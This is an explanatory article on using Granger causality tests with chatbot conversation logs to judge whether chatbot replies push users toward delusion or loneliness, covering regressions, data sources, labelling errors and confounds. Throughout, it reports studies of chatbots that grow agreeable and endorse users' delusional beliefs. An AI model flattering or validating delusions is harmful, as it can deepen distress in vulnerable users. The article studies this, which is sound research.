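# Granger causality on chatbot usage logs as evidence that a chatbot changes its users

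## What a Granger test asks, and why it is applied to chatbot logs

Granger causality is a statistical relation between two time series, which are quantities measured repeatedly over time. A series X Granger-causes a series Y if adding X's past to Y's own past and the other recorded variables improves the prediction of Y. The economist Clive Granger published the definition in 1969, and economists, neuroscientists and climate researchers have used tests for the relation for decades. Researchers have now begun to run the same test, and closely related tests, on records of people's conversations with chatbots.

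A usage log is a time-ordered list of one person's exchanges with a chatbot. A log might run from January to June and begin with messages about work and recipes. In March a few messages mention a secret mission, and by June nearly all of them do. (In other logs the person grows lonelier, or stops making decisions without the chatbot.) Over the same months the chatbot's replies become warmer and more agreeable. Perhaps a clinician or a court then has to judge whether the replies contributed to the change or whether it would have happened anyway. The person may already have been heading for a breakdown in January, and the replies may have changed only because the chatbot bases them on what the person writes. Both explanations fit a transcript in which the two sides escalate together, so reading it closely doesn't show which is right.

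The clinician wants to know the effect of the replies, meaning how the user's outcome would change if the replies were different and all else stayed the same. No log contains the replies that the chatbot didn't give. But a log does record when each turn (a message by the user or the chatbot) occurred, so an analyst can check whether Monday's replies help to predict the user's outcome on Tuesday once the user's outcomes on Sunday and Monday are known. A Granger test is a formal version of that check.

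### From weather forecasts to a definition

The mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed the idea at the end of a 1956 paper on the theory of prediction. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (Amblard and Michel, 2012) quotes the passage. Wiener suggested comparing the temperatures at nine in the morning in Boston and in Albany, which lies to the west. Weather there generally moves from west to east, so past temperatures in Albany should improve a forecast for Boston more than past temperatures in Boston improve a forecast for Albany. A pair of coefficients, one for each direction, would show whether they do. Wiener's other example was brain waves, where the same coefficients might show which part of the brain drives which. The physicist Dennis Gabor pointed Granger to the paper in 1959.

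Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, turned the suggestion into a definition, resting on the assumption that "the future cannot cause the past". Write $U$ for all the information in the universe up to the previous time step, and $U - X$ for the same information with the history of X taken out. Then X causes Y if

$$\sigma^2(Y \mid U) < \sigma^2(Y \mid U - X),$$

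where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors that the best possible predictor makes. In words, forecasts of Y get worse when the forecaster loses the history of X.

Nobody has all the information in the universe, and Granger called this part of the definition "completely unreal". In practice, researchers replace $U$ with the series they have. These series form the information set, which is everything the predictor is allowed to use, and the result of the test depends on which series are in it. Granger therefore specified that "causality" would mean "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D" for the rest of the 1969 paper, though the longer name did not come into common use.

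*Causality Networks* (Chattopadhyay, 2014) reports that Granger's 1980 definitions reserved the word "cause" for the universal information set. With any smaller set, a series that improves the prediction is only a "prima facie cause", a cause at first sight, with respect to that set. The qualification matters because adding variables to an analysis can reverse its conclusions about what Granger-causes what, as Hendry and Teräsvirta note in their memoir *Clive Granger* (2013).

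A Granger result can reverse even when the chatbot does have an effect. Suppose that long, absorbing replies keep a user awake, and that lack of sleep feeds the user's paranoia. An analyst with only the log may find that the replies Granger-cause the paranoia. A second analyst, who also has the user's sleep tracker data, may find that they don't, because the sleep data already contain everything in the replies that helps predict the next day's paranoia. The replies have the same effect in both analyses, which differ only in their information sets. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2022) describes the general pattern. When X drives Y and Y drives Z, X's history adds nothing to a forecast of Z that already uses Y's history.

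### Two regressions and an F statistic

In its usual form the test needs two regressions, which are equations that predict one quantity as a weighted sum of others. Let $Y_t$ be the user's score on day $t$, say how strongly the day's messages express a delusional belief on a scale from 0 to 10, and let $X_t$ be a score for how far the chatbot's replies that day agree with the user. A lag is the number of time steps between a predictor and the outcome. With two lags, the first equation, called the restricted regression, predicts the user's score from the user's own last two days:

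$$Y_t = a + b_1 Y_{t-1} + b_2 Y_{t-2} + e_t.$$

The full regression adds the chatbot's last two days:

$$Y_t = a + b_1 Y_{t-1} + b_2 Y_{t-2} + c_1 X_{t-1} + c_2 X_{t-2} + e_t.$$

A computer picks the weights in each equation that make the squared prediction errors $e_t$ add up to as little as possible. That minimum is the residual sum of squares, or RSS. The full regression can never do worse than the restricted one on the data used to fit it, since it could always set $c_1$ and $c_2$ to zero. Even a column of random numbers in place of X would lower the RSS a little. So the analyst has to find out whether the drop is bigger than useless predictors would produce, and the F statistic is the standard yardstick:

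$$F = \frac{(RSS_{restricted} - RSS_{full})/q}{RSS_{full}/(n-k)}.$$

$n$ is the number of days, $q$ is the number of coefficients that the full regression adds, and $k$ is its total number of coefficients. The numerator is the improvement per added coefficient, and the denominator estimates the variance of the remaining errors. If the chatbot's past doesn't help with prediction, F should be near 1.

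Now some numbers. An analyst has 120 days of scores (the log itself must start two days earlier, because the first prediction needs two lags). The restricted regression leaves an RSS of 80 and the full regression an RSS of 74. Two coefficients are new, so $q = 2$, and the full regression has five, counting the constant, so $k = 5$. Then

$$F = \frac{(80-74)/2}{74/115} = \frac{3}{0.643} \approx 4.7.$$

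The corresponding p-value is about 0.01. If the chatbot's past agreement added nothing to the prediction, and the regression were otherwise correct, an F at least this large would occur in roughly one log in ninety. Because the p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, the analyst reports that the chatbot's agreement Granger-causes the user's delusional score, relative to an information set containing only these two series.

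This is a modest finding. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the chatbot is 99% certain to influence the user, and it does not measure how much the replies matter. In this example, the typical prediction error falls from about 0.83 of a point to about 0.80, a difference too small to notice in a single day's forecast. The p-value also depends on the length of the log. With the same proportional improvement, a 30-day log would give an F of about 1.0 and a p-value near 0.4, while a 1,200-day log would give an F of about 48 and a tiny p-value.

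F also has no sign, so chatbot agreement that precedes a calmer day for the user can pass the test as easily as agreement that precedes a worse one. A report that gives F without the coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ omits the direction of the association, which is what a clinician would most want to see. The two coefficients can also have opposite signs, as when a rise after one day mostly disappears after two.

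Granger's definitions also assume stationary series, whose average and spread stay the same over time. The kind of user who prompts the test, someone who slides into delusion over six months, has a score that climbs, so it isn't stationary. Analysts often get around this by using day-to-day changes instead of levels. But differencing discards information about how the series move together in the long run, which is most of what worries people about a user who has drifted over months. Friedrich, Margaritella and Smeekes (2023) point out this loss for temperature records in *High-Dimensional Granger Causality for Climatic Attribution*, and they add extra lags to their regressions to avoid differencing.

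Granger wanted a stricter test than this F test. His definition concerns forecasts, but the F test evaluates a model on the same days used to fit it. According to Hendry and Teräsvirta, Granger was disappointed that most users of the method went no further than the F test. With a 120-day log, the stricter test would fit both regressions on, say, the first 80 days and compare their errors on the last 40. Extra coefficients that only fitted noise would then tend to make the forecasts worse.

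### Prediction and effect

In the tutorial *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, Elvira (2026) warns that the name can mislead, because the method detects predictive relations among measured signals, not causal relations among the mechanisms behind them. Yuan and Shou note that many philosophers and scientists would say X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. Passing a Granger test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having an effect. In the sleep example, the test missed an effect. A chatbot that has no effect can also pass the test when a hidden common cause, such as the user's unrecorded mood, influences both the replies and the user's later messages.

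Hendry (2017), in *Granger Causality*, gives a positive result the least weight. Hendry argues that adding lags of a variable to a model and checking whether they are significant "certainly confuses correlations with causes", and cannot reveal causality unless the analyst can prove that the starting set contained every variable there is. Friedrich and colleagues accept that a result from two series has a clear meaning as a statement about predictability, but they find it hard to interpret causally and recommend making the information set as large as possible.

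Hendry is right about proof, but a Granger test can still provide evidence without revealing causality in his sense. In *Testing for Causality*, an essay first published in 1980, Granger (2001) suggested reading such tests in a Bayesian way, as a reason to revise a prior opinion. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst initially sees a 50% chance that the replies have an effect, and that the test comes out positive in 80% of logs where there is an effect and 5% of logs where there is none. A positive result should then raise the analyst's 50% to 94%. But the 5% holds only if the regression is correct and nothing important is missing from the information set. If gaps in the record raise the false positive rate to 40%, the same result raises the analyst's 50% only to 67%. The analyst can't tell from the F statistic or the p-value which rate applies, and needs outside knowledge of how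 often the test goes wrong on data of this kind.

### Testing in both directions

A chatbot's reply is a response to the user, and the user's next message is partly a response to the reply. Granger used the word "feedback" for cases where each of two series helps to predict the other. He wrote his 1969 paper largely to deal with feedback, because the older statistical tools became hard to interpret when influence ran both ways.

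The remedy is to run the test again with the roles exchanged. This time, the restricted regression predicts the chatbot's agreement from its own last two days, and the full regression adds the user's last two days. If this lowers the RSS in the 120-day log from 90 to 72, F is about 14.4, with a p-value of about three in a million. To compare the strength of the two directions, one can take the logarithm of the ratio of the two regressions' error variances, a measure that Elvira credits to the econometrician John Geweke. Using the RSS figures as a stand-in for the variances, this is $\ln(80/74) \approx 0.08$ from chatbot to user and $\ln(90/72) \approx 0.22$ from user to chatbot. Someone who ran only the first test would report that the chatbot leads the user. Given both results, a fairer description is a loop in which the chatbot follows the user more closely than the user follows the chatbot.

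The second direction, from user to chatbot, also affects how much harm a real effect could do. If both links are causal, a one-point rise in the user's score raises the chatbot's agreement by 0.6 of a point the next day, and a one-point rise in agreement raises the user's score by 0.2 of a point the day after that. The original one-point rise therefore adds 0.12 of a point to the user's score within two days, beyond whatever part of the rise persists on its own. If the chatbot did not react to the user, a one-point rise in its agreement would still raise the user's score by 0.2, but there would be no such feedback.

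Granger's own work shows why it helps to test both directions, not only the expected one. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) studied advertising and consumer spending in the United States, judging their models by how well they forecast data held back from the fitting. They found some evidence that spending drives advertising. In the direction most people would expect, they could not reject the hypothesis that advertising does not drive spending.

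Two series can also depend on each other when the Granger test is negative in both directions. Yuan and Shou describe a pair of series that copy each other perfectly, so that each one's value today is the other's value yesterday. Each series then repeats its own value from two days earlier, so its own past predicts it perfectly and the other series adds nothing. Neither Granger-causes the other, although each completely determines the other's next value. No real conversation is this exact, but a user and a chatbot that mirror each other's tone very closely come nearer to this case than most pairs of series do. The more exact the mirroring, the less each one's past can improve a prediction of the other, and the harder it is for a Granger test to detect their influence on each other.

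### The case for using logs

The obvious alternative is an experiment that randomly assigns people to an agreeable chatbot or a blunt one. Later differences between the groups could not then come from differences in who chose which chatbot. But the outcomes of interest are harms, and it would be unethical to assign people to a chatbot built to encourage delusions and wait to see who became ill, though how much this rules out in practice is disputed. Severe outcomes may also be too rare to detect. If one user in 10,000 develops delusions in a given year, a year-long trial with 1,000 participants would produce 0.1 cases on average.

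Yuan and Shou make a similar argument for ecology, where deliberately disturbing an ecosystem can be impractical or cause unforeseen damage, while observational records keep accumulating. Chatbot logs also accumulate whether or not anyone plans a study. They can cover months of a person's life, and they contain what the person wrote at the time. An interview after a crisis depends on memory, and someone who has just come out of a delusion may remember poorly how it began.

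The remaining reason to run a Granger test on a log, rather than simply correlate the two scores, is time order. Granger's 1980 essay opens with a thought experiment in which X and Y are the only two variables in the universe and are strongly correlated. If we then learn that X does not cause Y, the correlation becomes a reason to believe that Y causes X. In a log, the dates can supply this knowledge. Tuesday's messages cannot have caused Monday's replies, so if Monday's replies help to predict Tuesday's messages, the analyst can rule out that the messages caused the replies. A correlation between the two scores on the same day does not rule this out, since the chatbot may simply have been agreeing with what the user had already written.

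Including the user's own lags in both regressions also addresses a second weakness of plain correlation, which is that two slowly wandering series often look related when they are not. Hendry and Teräsvirta recall a 1926 demonstration by the statistician Udny Yule that used unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A standard significance test that should have given a false positive 5% of the time gave one more than 70% of the time. Similarly, a user's delusional score and a chatbot's warmth can both drift upward over six months for separate reasons and still be strongly correlated. A Granger test reduces this problem considerably because it counts the chatbot's past only where it helps predict what the user's own recent days do not. The test cannot remove the influence of something the log never recorded, because the thought experiment worked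 only in a universe with two variables.

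## Turning conversations into time series

The 120-day log in the earlier example already had two columns of scores, but a real log is text. Before running any regression, the analyst has to decide whose logs to use, how long each time step lasts, which reply to pair with which message, and how to turn a message into a number. Some of these decisions can reverse the result of the test.

### Who is in the logs

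The companies that run chatbots have the fullest logs. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months, linking each person's conversations through OpenAI's internal account identifiers. Even a company has little information about its users, and OpenAI did not collect their gender or earlier experience with AI. When some users' conversations grew more emotional, Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model's behaviour or something outside it, such as a life event, had caused the change. They also labelled only the voice conversations, so the series leave out anything the same people typed to ChatGPT.

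Outside researchers rarely get such records, so some ask users to donate their own. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 people to request their histories under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and share them. Donors needed at least 100 conversations spread over at least 90 days. This rule ensures long series but excludes light users and anyone who quit after a month, which may include people who left because of bad experiences. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, set no such minimum for their 1,252 donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, though all of them did paid online piecework and were willing to share their chats for money. Later analyses can still exclude light users. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used the same donations but excluded people with ten or fewer messages, one of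 the cuts that left 1,057 donors.

A donated history covers only one product. A ChatGPT export doesn't show whether someone also took the same worry to Gemini or to the assistant inside WhatsApp. It also omits conversations that people hide or delete, which are unlikely to be a random sample. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a small study of students, three mentioned using temporary chats and two mentioned removing their chat histories.

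The most important donors here are the 19 in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found them through a survey, a support group for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and referrals from journalists. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. That suits a study of what delusional conversations look like, but the sample therefore has no one who talked to an equally agreeable chatbot and stayed well.

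The third source, WildChat, is a public collection of conversations from a site that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share the transcripts. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), it includes both sides of each conversation, with timestamps, the user's country and a hashed (scrambled) IP address. One released version omits conversations that a filter flagged as toxic, which can leave gaps in a person's record.

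Internet addresses identify people unreliably, because somebody who changes networks is counted as two users and a household on one router is counted as one. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with Microsoft's records of about 12,000 Bing Copilot users, whom Microsoft identified by logins and cookies. To exclude shared networks from WildChat, they discarded the busiest addresses and any that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, which removed 677,000 conversations. They also found many automated requests in the later data and an unusually large share of expert users. Most of the remaining records are too short for a time series. Karnam and colleagues counted 2.6 million WildChat users, of whom nearly 95% had a single conversation and only 837 met the 100-conversation, 90-day rule. WildChat users also know beforehand that researchers will see what they type,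 which may change what they write.

With any of these sources, the series has to follow the same people throughout. Across all Copilot users, the complexity of messages grew about 1.5-fold in six months, but within individual users it grew by only 6–10%. Most of the rise came from newcomers who wrote differently from the start. Averaging over everyone active on each day would therefore show a change that few people underwent. Changes within people do occur, though. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of conversations in which users expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points between a donor's first three active months and last three.

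A log does not record why it ends. The user may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or gone into hospital. A transcript also omits some of what shaped the chatbot's replies, which can include a system prompt (standing instructions from the company), instructions that the user wrote once in the settings, and "memory" (notes kept from earlier conversations). ChatGPT's export marks some of this material as hidden. Moore and colleagues dropped the hidden messages from their logs, but noted that such messages can influence the visible reply. All the material that shaped the replies belongs in the information set, but most analyses lack it.

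### Turns, days and weeks

The finest possible time step is a single turn. Moore and colleagues' 19 donors supplied 391,562 turns, but these are spread very unevenly across conversations and donors. The median conversation has 14 messages, about seven from each side, so a regression with two lags has only five user messages to predict. The mean is about 82 messages because some conversations run into the thousands, and one donor wrote or received 31% of all the messages. An analysis that pools the turns and weights them equally therefore mostly describes very long conversations and a few people.

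Using each turn as a time step suits an outcome that can change within minutes, such as whether a message endorses a delusion. Loneliness changes more slowly, so days or weeks suit it better. Phang and colleagues computed, for each user and day, the fraction of conversations that showed a given emotional sign. That fraction is undefined on a day without conversations, and entering a zero would treat missing data as evidence that the sign was absent. Hicke and Tomlinson instead numbered only the days on which a person was active. Their steps 4 and 5 may be consecutive days or three weeks apart, so a lag of one step has no fixed length.

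A longer time step also hides the order of events inside it. Suppose the chatbot flatters a user at 9 a.m., the user writes something paranoid at noon, and the chatbot agrees at 3 p.m. In a daily series, these events share one row, so an influence that works within hours shows up only as a same-day correlation.

Treating each conversation as one time step is difficult because people return to old conversations. In Karnam and colleagues' data, the average conversation lasted 16.6 hours from beginning to end, so two conversations can overlap and have no clear order. A single label for a whole conversation can also mislead. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella assigned topics from the first five exchanges, which takes less processing but misses later changes of topic. In part of their work, Phang and colleagues flagged a conversation if any message in it was flagged, and they warn that this produces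 false alarms in long conversations. If a labeller wrongly flags 2% of ordinary messages, independently of one another, it will flag 18% of ordinary ten-message conversations and 87% of ordinary hundred-message ones. An analyst who didn't adjust for length would conclude from these false alarms that longer conversations are more emotional.

### Which reply goes with which message

A chatbot's reply comes after the user's message, and an analyst who ignores this order can miss the user's influence on the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot's reply endorses a delusion exactly when the message it answers does. The analyst makes one row per exchange, with a label for the user's message and a label for the chatbot's reply, and tests whether the previous row's user label helps predict the current chatbot label. It adds nothing, because the test already uses the previous row's chatbot label, which is identical.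 The analyst therefore finds that the user has no influence on the chatbot, even though the chatbot copies the user perfectly. The same table does work for testing the chatbot's influence on the user, because the previous row contains the last reply the user read before writing the current message.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the same 19 donors to model how user and chatbot influence each other. It avoids the mistake by giving each speaker a separate clock that advances only when that speaker sends a message. To predict a user's message, the model uses that user's earlier messages and any chatbot messages sent since the user's last one. To predict a chatbot's reply, it uses the chatbot's earlier replies and the user message that came just before.

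ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree, because a new branch starts whenever a user asks for a new reply or edits an earlier message. To get a single sequence of messages, Moore and colleagues kept the branch that was current at the time of export or, where the file didn't mark one, the longest. This is reasonable, but it discards replies that the user may have read and rejected. Eight of the 19 donors had also supplied PDF or Word files for which the researchers had no timestamps. Those files give the order of messages within a conversation, which is enough for an analysis by turns but not for a daily series.

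Mehta and colleagues reset all influence to zero whenever a new conversation starts. If a user closes one conversation on Friday convinced of being watched, and opens another on Monday with the same conviction, the model treats Monday's first message as having no history. Joining the conversations end to end would also be wrong, because Friday's last reply would count as one turn ago, as if it had arrived thirty seconds earlier. Resetting is probably the safer choice for a chatbot without memory, which starts each conversation afresh. It is less convincing for the user, and some of these donors worked hard to carry things across conversations. One kept pasting the same ritual message into new conversations to preserve the chatbot's personality. The estimates therefore omit any influence that outlasts a conversation.

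### Labelling delusional messages

In both studies, a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, labels the messages. For each of 28 codes, such as "the user demonstrates delusional thinking", the model receives a description of the code with examples, the message to judge and the three messages before it. It returns a short rationale, the quotations that support its decision and a score from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counts as a yes for the delusion codes, but some other codes, including those about self-harm and violence, require at least 9. A message counts as delusional only if its writer appears to believe something physically impossible, logically impossible or extremely implausible. Fiction, jokes, common religious beliefs and most sexual role-play don't count.

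This procedure labeled 27,677 of the users' messages (15.3%) and 59,822 of the chatbots' (28.6%) as endorsing a delusion. To check the labels, three of the researchers independently judged each message in a sample without seeing the model's answer, and the majority view was treated as correct. Precision is the share of flagged messages that the majority also considered delusional. Recall is the share of messages the majority considered delusional that the model flagged. Kappa measures how much the human judges agreed beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance would produce.

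| | Precision | Recall | Human agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot messages | .75 | .82 | .60 |
| User messages | .67 | .80 | .53 |

Of every 100 user messages the model flags as delusional, 67 are delusional and 33 are not. If those 67 are 80% of all the delusional messages, there are about 84 in total, and the model misses 17. For every 100 chatbot messages it flags, the model is wrong about 25 and misses about 16 others. At a precision of .67, about 9,000 of the 27,677 user messages flagged in the whole collection are not delusional by the researchers' own standard. That standard is itself uncertain, since all three judges agreed on only 13 of the 20 user messages in the check.

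Twenty messages is a very small sample. The model had flagged 12 of them, and the human majority agreed on eight. That is a precision of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 35% to 90%. For another code, violent thoughts, the small sample gave a precision of 80%, but when two of the researchers checked all 133 messages the model had flagged, they confirmed only 82 (62%).

The published recall of .80 also comes from an unrepresentative sample. The researchers chose half of the 20 messages because the model had flagged them and the other half at random, so unflagged messages make up 40% of the sample but 85% of what users wrote. The human judges rated two of the eight unflagged messages as delusional. If a quarter of all 153,244 unflagged user messages were delusional, the model missed about 38,000, twice as many as it correctly found, and recall was about a third. Eight messages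 are too few to establish that, and the confidence interval around two in eight allows a recall anywhere between about 16% and 79%, which puts .80 at the optimistic end.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as free of error. Even random errors would be a problem, and these may not be random, because each label also draws on the three preceding messages, which usually include two from the chatbot. If a user types "yes, exactly", the label depends on what the chatbot has just written. This is often correct, since agreeing with a delusion is a way of endorsing it. But when the label on a short message is wrong, the error may follow the chatbot's previous reply, and such errors can look like the chatbot influencing the user.

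Labels of this sort often have poor agreement, and sometimes a label measures something other than its name suggests. Hicke and Tomlinson asked a model whether each conversation had completed the user's task. Two human judges agreed on only 62% of a test sample (a kappa of .25). In many of the "incomplete" conversations, the user had no task and had typed something like "Hi". Karnam and colleagues report accuracies of 70–83% for their labels, but their labelling model could not process conversations beyond a certain length, which is a problem because extremely long conversations worry people most.

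### What was typed and what was believed

Even a perfect labeller would describe only the text. Mehta and colleagues state that their labels capture the content of messages, not belief, conviction, distress or clinical state. A novelist can type a hundred sentences about secret agents without believing any of them, and an angry person can feel better after writing "I'll kill him". Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the model separate role-play from sincere statements.

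Mehta and colleagues note that several conversations in these logs seem to have begun as fiction and turned into belief. One donor wrote a screenplay with ChatGPT, had it play a recurring character, and gradually fell in love with the character. A label that excludes fiction stays at zero during the role-play and changes to one when the labeller decides that the user means it. If the user started to believe a week earlier, the change appears in the series a week late. This delay is worse than an ordinary misclassification for a Granger test, which depends entirely on what came first, because a chatbot reply from that week would seem to precede a belief that the user already held.

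A user's belief can also grow while the label falls. Someone who is half-persuaded may argue for the conspiracy in every message. Once certain, the same person may only ask what a lawyer costs or how to reach a newspaper, without endorsing the conspiracy. Wellbeing is even harder to see. A lonely user who asks only for help with spreadsheets will look fine in the log, and so will a user who stops sleeping but never mentions it. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses or records of mental health outcomes to compare with most of their donors' messages.

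Surveys measure the outcome more directly, because people report how they feel. In the randomised experiment that made up half of Phang and colleagues' study, participants filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and again after four weeks. They also answered weekly questions about their emotional state and a short daily one about their mood after using ChatGPT. These answers can reveal loneliness in someone who types only about spreadsheets. But people have to remember how they felt, and they may not want to admit it. They also get tired of answering, and only 981 of the 2,539 people who joined completed the study. The biggest problem is that surveys are infrequent. With two lags, four weekly answers leave two usable rows per person, compared with 26 for a daily question over the same period. A test on survey data therefore has to combine many people and assume that they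 respond in similar ways.

Phang and colleagues compared survey answers with conversation labels for about 400 users. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend also had more conversations with signs of affection or requests for support, so the labels reflect some real differences between people. A Granger test needs labels that also track changes within one person. Somebody whose messages are always affectionate may feel much lonelier in March than in February without writing any differently.

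The gap between text and belief affects only the user's series. The chatbot's reply reaches the user as text or speech, so a label on the transcript describes, however imperfectly, the thing whose effect is being studied. The user's message is only indirect evidence of the outcome. When the outcome is loneliness or mood, this is a good reason to measure the chatbot's behavior from the log and the user's state with a questionnaire, even though the time step then can't be shorter than the interval between questionnaires.

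## How a chatbot with no influence can pass the test

A score for a user's message measures the user's state imperfectly. The chatbot's reply provides a second imperfect measurement, because it responds to what the user wrote. Two imperfect measurements usually predict better than one, so the replies can help forecast the user's next message even if the user never reads them. A Granger test can therefore show a large effect when the chatbot has no influence.

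### A hidden mood

Let $M_t$ be the user's mood when writing message $t$, with high values meaning more agitated. Nobody records it. It varies around zero with a variance of 1, and on average 80% of any departure from zero carries over to the next message:

$$M_{t+1} = 0.8\,M_t + w_{t+1}.$$

The term $w$ is new, unpredictable change. Its variance is 0.36, which keeps the variance of mood at 1.

A language model scores how agitated each message sounds. Its score is $U_t = M_t + e_t$, where the error $e$ also has a variance of 1, so half of the variance in the score is unrelated to mood. The chatbot works from the whole message instead of a single score, and its tone follows mood more closely. The tone of its reply is $C_t = M_t + d_t$, where $d$ has a variance of only 0.25. The errors are independent of each other and of everything earlier. The reply does not appear in the equation for mood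 or the one for the user's score, so changing the replies would not change the user's messages.

An analyst who has only the two tone scores now predicts $U_{t+1}$ from $U_t$ and $C_t$. The user's score has a variance of 2, the chatbot's has a variance of 1.25, and the covariance between them is 1. Each has a covariance of 0.8 with the user's next score. The best weights, $b$ for the user's own past and $c$ for the chatbot's, therefore solve

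$$2b + c = 0.8, \qquad b + 1.25c = 0.8,$$

which gives $b = 0.13$ and $c = 0.53$. The chatbot gets four times the weight of the user's own previous message because its tone is the better reading of the mood.

With the user's past alone, the prediction error has a variance of 1.68. Adding the chatbot lowers it to 1.47. For 200 messages,

$$F = \frac{1.68 - 1.467}{1.467/197} \approx 29,$$

with a p-value of about one in four million. An analyst who read the coefficient as an effect would conclude that making a reply one point calmer makes the next message about half a point calmer. The true figure is zero.

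A longer log makes the false result look even more certain. With 2,000 messages, F would be about 290. More lags don't solve the problem either. Even if both regressions used an unlimited past, adding the chatbot's past would still lower the error variance from 1.60 to 1.45. The chatbot does Granger-cause the user's tone relative to an information set that omits mood, but it is a mistake to treat that as influence.

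Testing the other direction as well doesn't expose the mistake. If the analyst predicts each reply from the message it answers and the previous reply, F is about 55. The analyst would then describe a feedback loop in which the chatbot follows the user and the user follows the chatbot less closely, even though the chatbot has no influence on the user.

### How much measurement error it takes

Write $s$ for the variance of the error in the user's score and $v$ for that in the chatbot's. The false coefficient is then

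$$c = \frac{0.8\,s}{s + v + sv}.$$

When $s$ is zero, the user's score is the mood itself, and the chatbot's reading adds no information. So $c$ is zero too, as long as the chatbot's reading has some error of its own. With $v$ fixed at 0.25, the values are as follows.

| Error variance in the user's score | Weight on the user's past | False weight on the chatbot | Approximate F, 200 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
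| 1 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 6 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |

In the row with an error variance of 0.1, mood accounts for 91% of the variation in the user's score, far more than researchers can expect from their labels for real logs. The test still comes out positive, with a p-value of about 0.015.

The lopsidedness of the formula is general. *On the Sensitivity of Granger Causality to Errors‐In‐Variables, Linear Transformations and Subsampling* (Anderson, Deistler and Dufour, 2018) proved that independent noise in the supposed cause can't create a false Granger relation if the outcome is free of noise, but that noise in the outcome nearly always creates one unless the two series are unrelated. The paper also found that small errors do little harm, because the false improvement in prediction shrinks roughly with the square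 of the noise variance. Halving an already small error variance cuts the improvement to about a quarter.

This asymmetry is unfortunate for chatbot logs because the outcome is the harder of the two series to measure. The theorem also assumes that the noise is independent of both series, which may not hold if the labels draw on the preceding replies. Even a perfect labeller would leave some error, because what a user writes can differ from how the user feels.

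### Topics, delays, averages and trends

Anything that persists and shows up in both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies can play the same role as mood. Someone going through a divorce may discuss it for forty messages. The chatbot stays solemn throughout, but the user's scores vary because some messages are emotional and others are short practical questions, such as "ok, and the car?" The chatbot's solemn replies may then predict the user's next emotional message better than the user's last message does.

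A common cause can also affect the chatbot's tone before the user's, and then even perfect measurement of the user's tone won't help. Suppose someone loses a job on Monday. On Tuesday the person asks practical questions about severance pay in a neutral tone, and the chatbot adds some sympathy. On Wednesday the person despairs. Now let unrelated daily shocks with a variance of 1 move the chatbot's tone after one day and the user's after two, with other independent influences of variance 1 on each. The user's past tone doesn't yet reflect the shock, so it predicts nothing. The chatbot's previous reply gets a coefficient of 0.5, with an F of about 66 for 200 days, so sympathy seems to cause despair. *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (Meng, 2020) describes the same problem with delays of two and four steps.

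A hidden common cause raises the scores of false links more in some systems than in others. *Mask2Cause* (2026), which presents a method for finding links among many series, reports a test on simulated data in which one hidden series drove four of the ten recorded ones. In a linear system, false links among those four scored 10–22% higher than other false links. In a chaotic system, the difference was only 1%.

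Averaging data over time can make a chatbot with no influence pass the test. Suppose a user's tone carries over from one day to the next with a coefficient of 0.8 and is measured without error, and a chatbot with a memory feature exactly copies the user's tone from the day before. In daily data, the chatbot's tone adds nothing to a forecast based on the user's own past tone. But if the analyst averages both series over two-day blocks, the chatbot's previous block gets a coefficient of −0.38 in a forecast of the user's next one, as if the chatbot calmed the user down. With 200 blocks, F is about 12. This happens because the user's two-day average doesn't show whether the user was more agitated on the first day or the second. The chatbot's average runs a day behind, so for a given user average, a high chatbot average means that the agitation came early and is already fading.

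Keeping every second observation, instead of averaging, can also create Granger causality that is absent from the full data. Anderson and colleagues constructed a pair of series in which the first does not Granger-cause the second when all observations are used but does when only every second one is kept.

When the user and the chatbot both follow a trend, the hidden common cause is time. A user may write more emotionally over the months while company updates make the chatbot warmer. The user's noisy score for one day is a poor measure of how far their trend has progressed, so the chatbot's score can help predict the user's next score simply because it also reflects the date. This problem is easier to fix than the others because the analyst knows the date and can add it to both regressions. But a simple count of days captures only a straight-line trend, and a model update is more like a sudden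 jump.

### How a real influence can go missing

A common cause can also hide a real effect. Suppose the chatbot in the mood example does affect the user: a reply one point more agitated makes the next message sound 0.61 of a point calmer, perhaps because the user feels heard, but leaves the underlying mood unchanged. This real calming effect almost exactly offsets the false agitating one, so the regression gives the chatbot a coefficient of about 0.004 and the analyst would report no influence.

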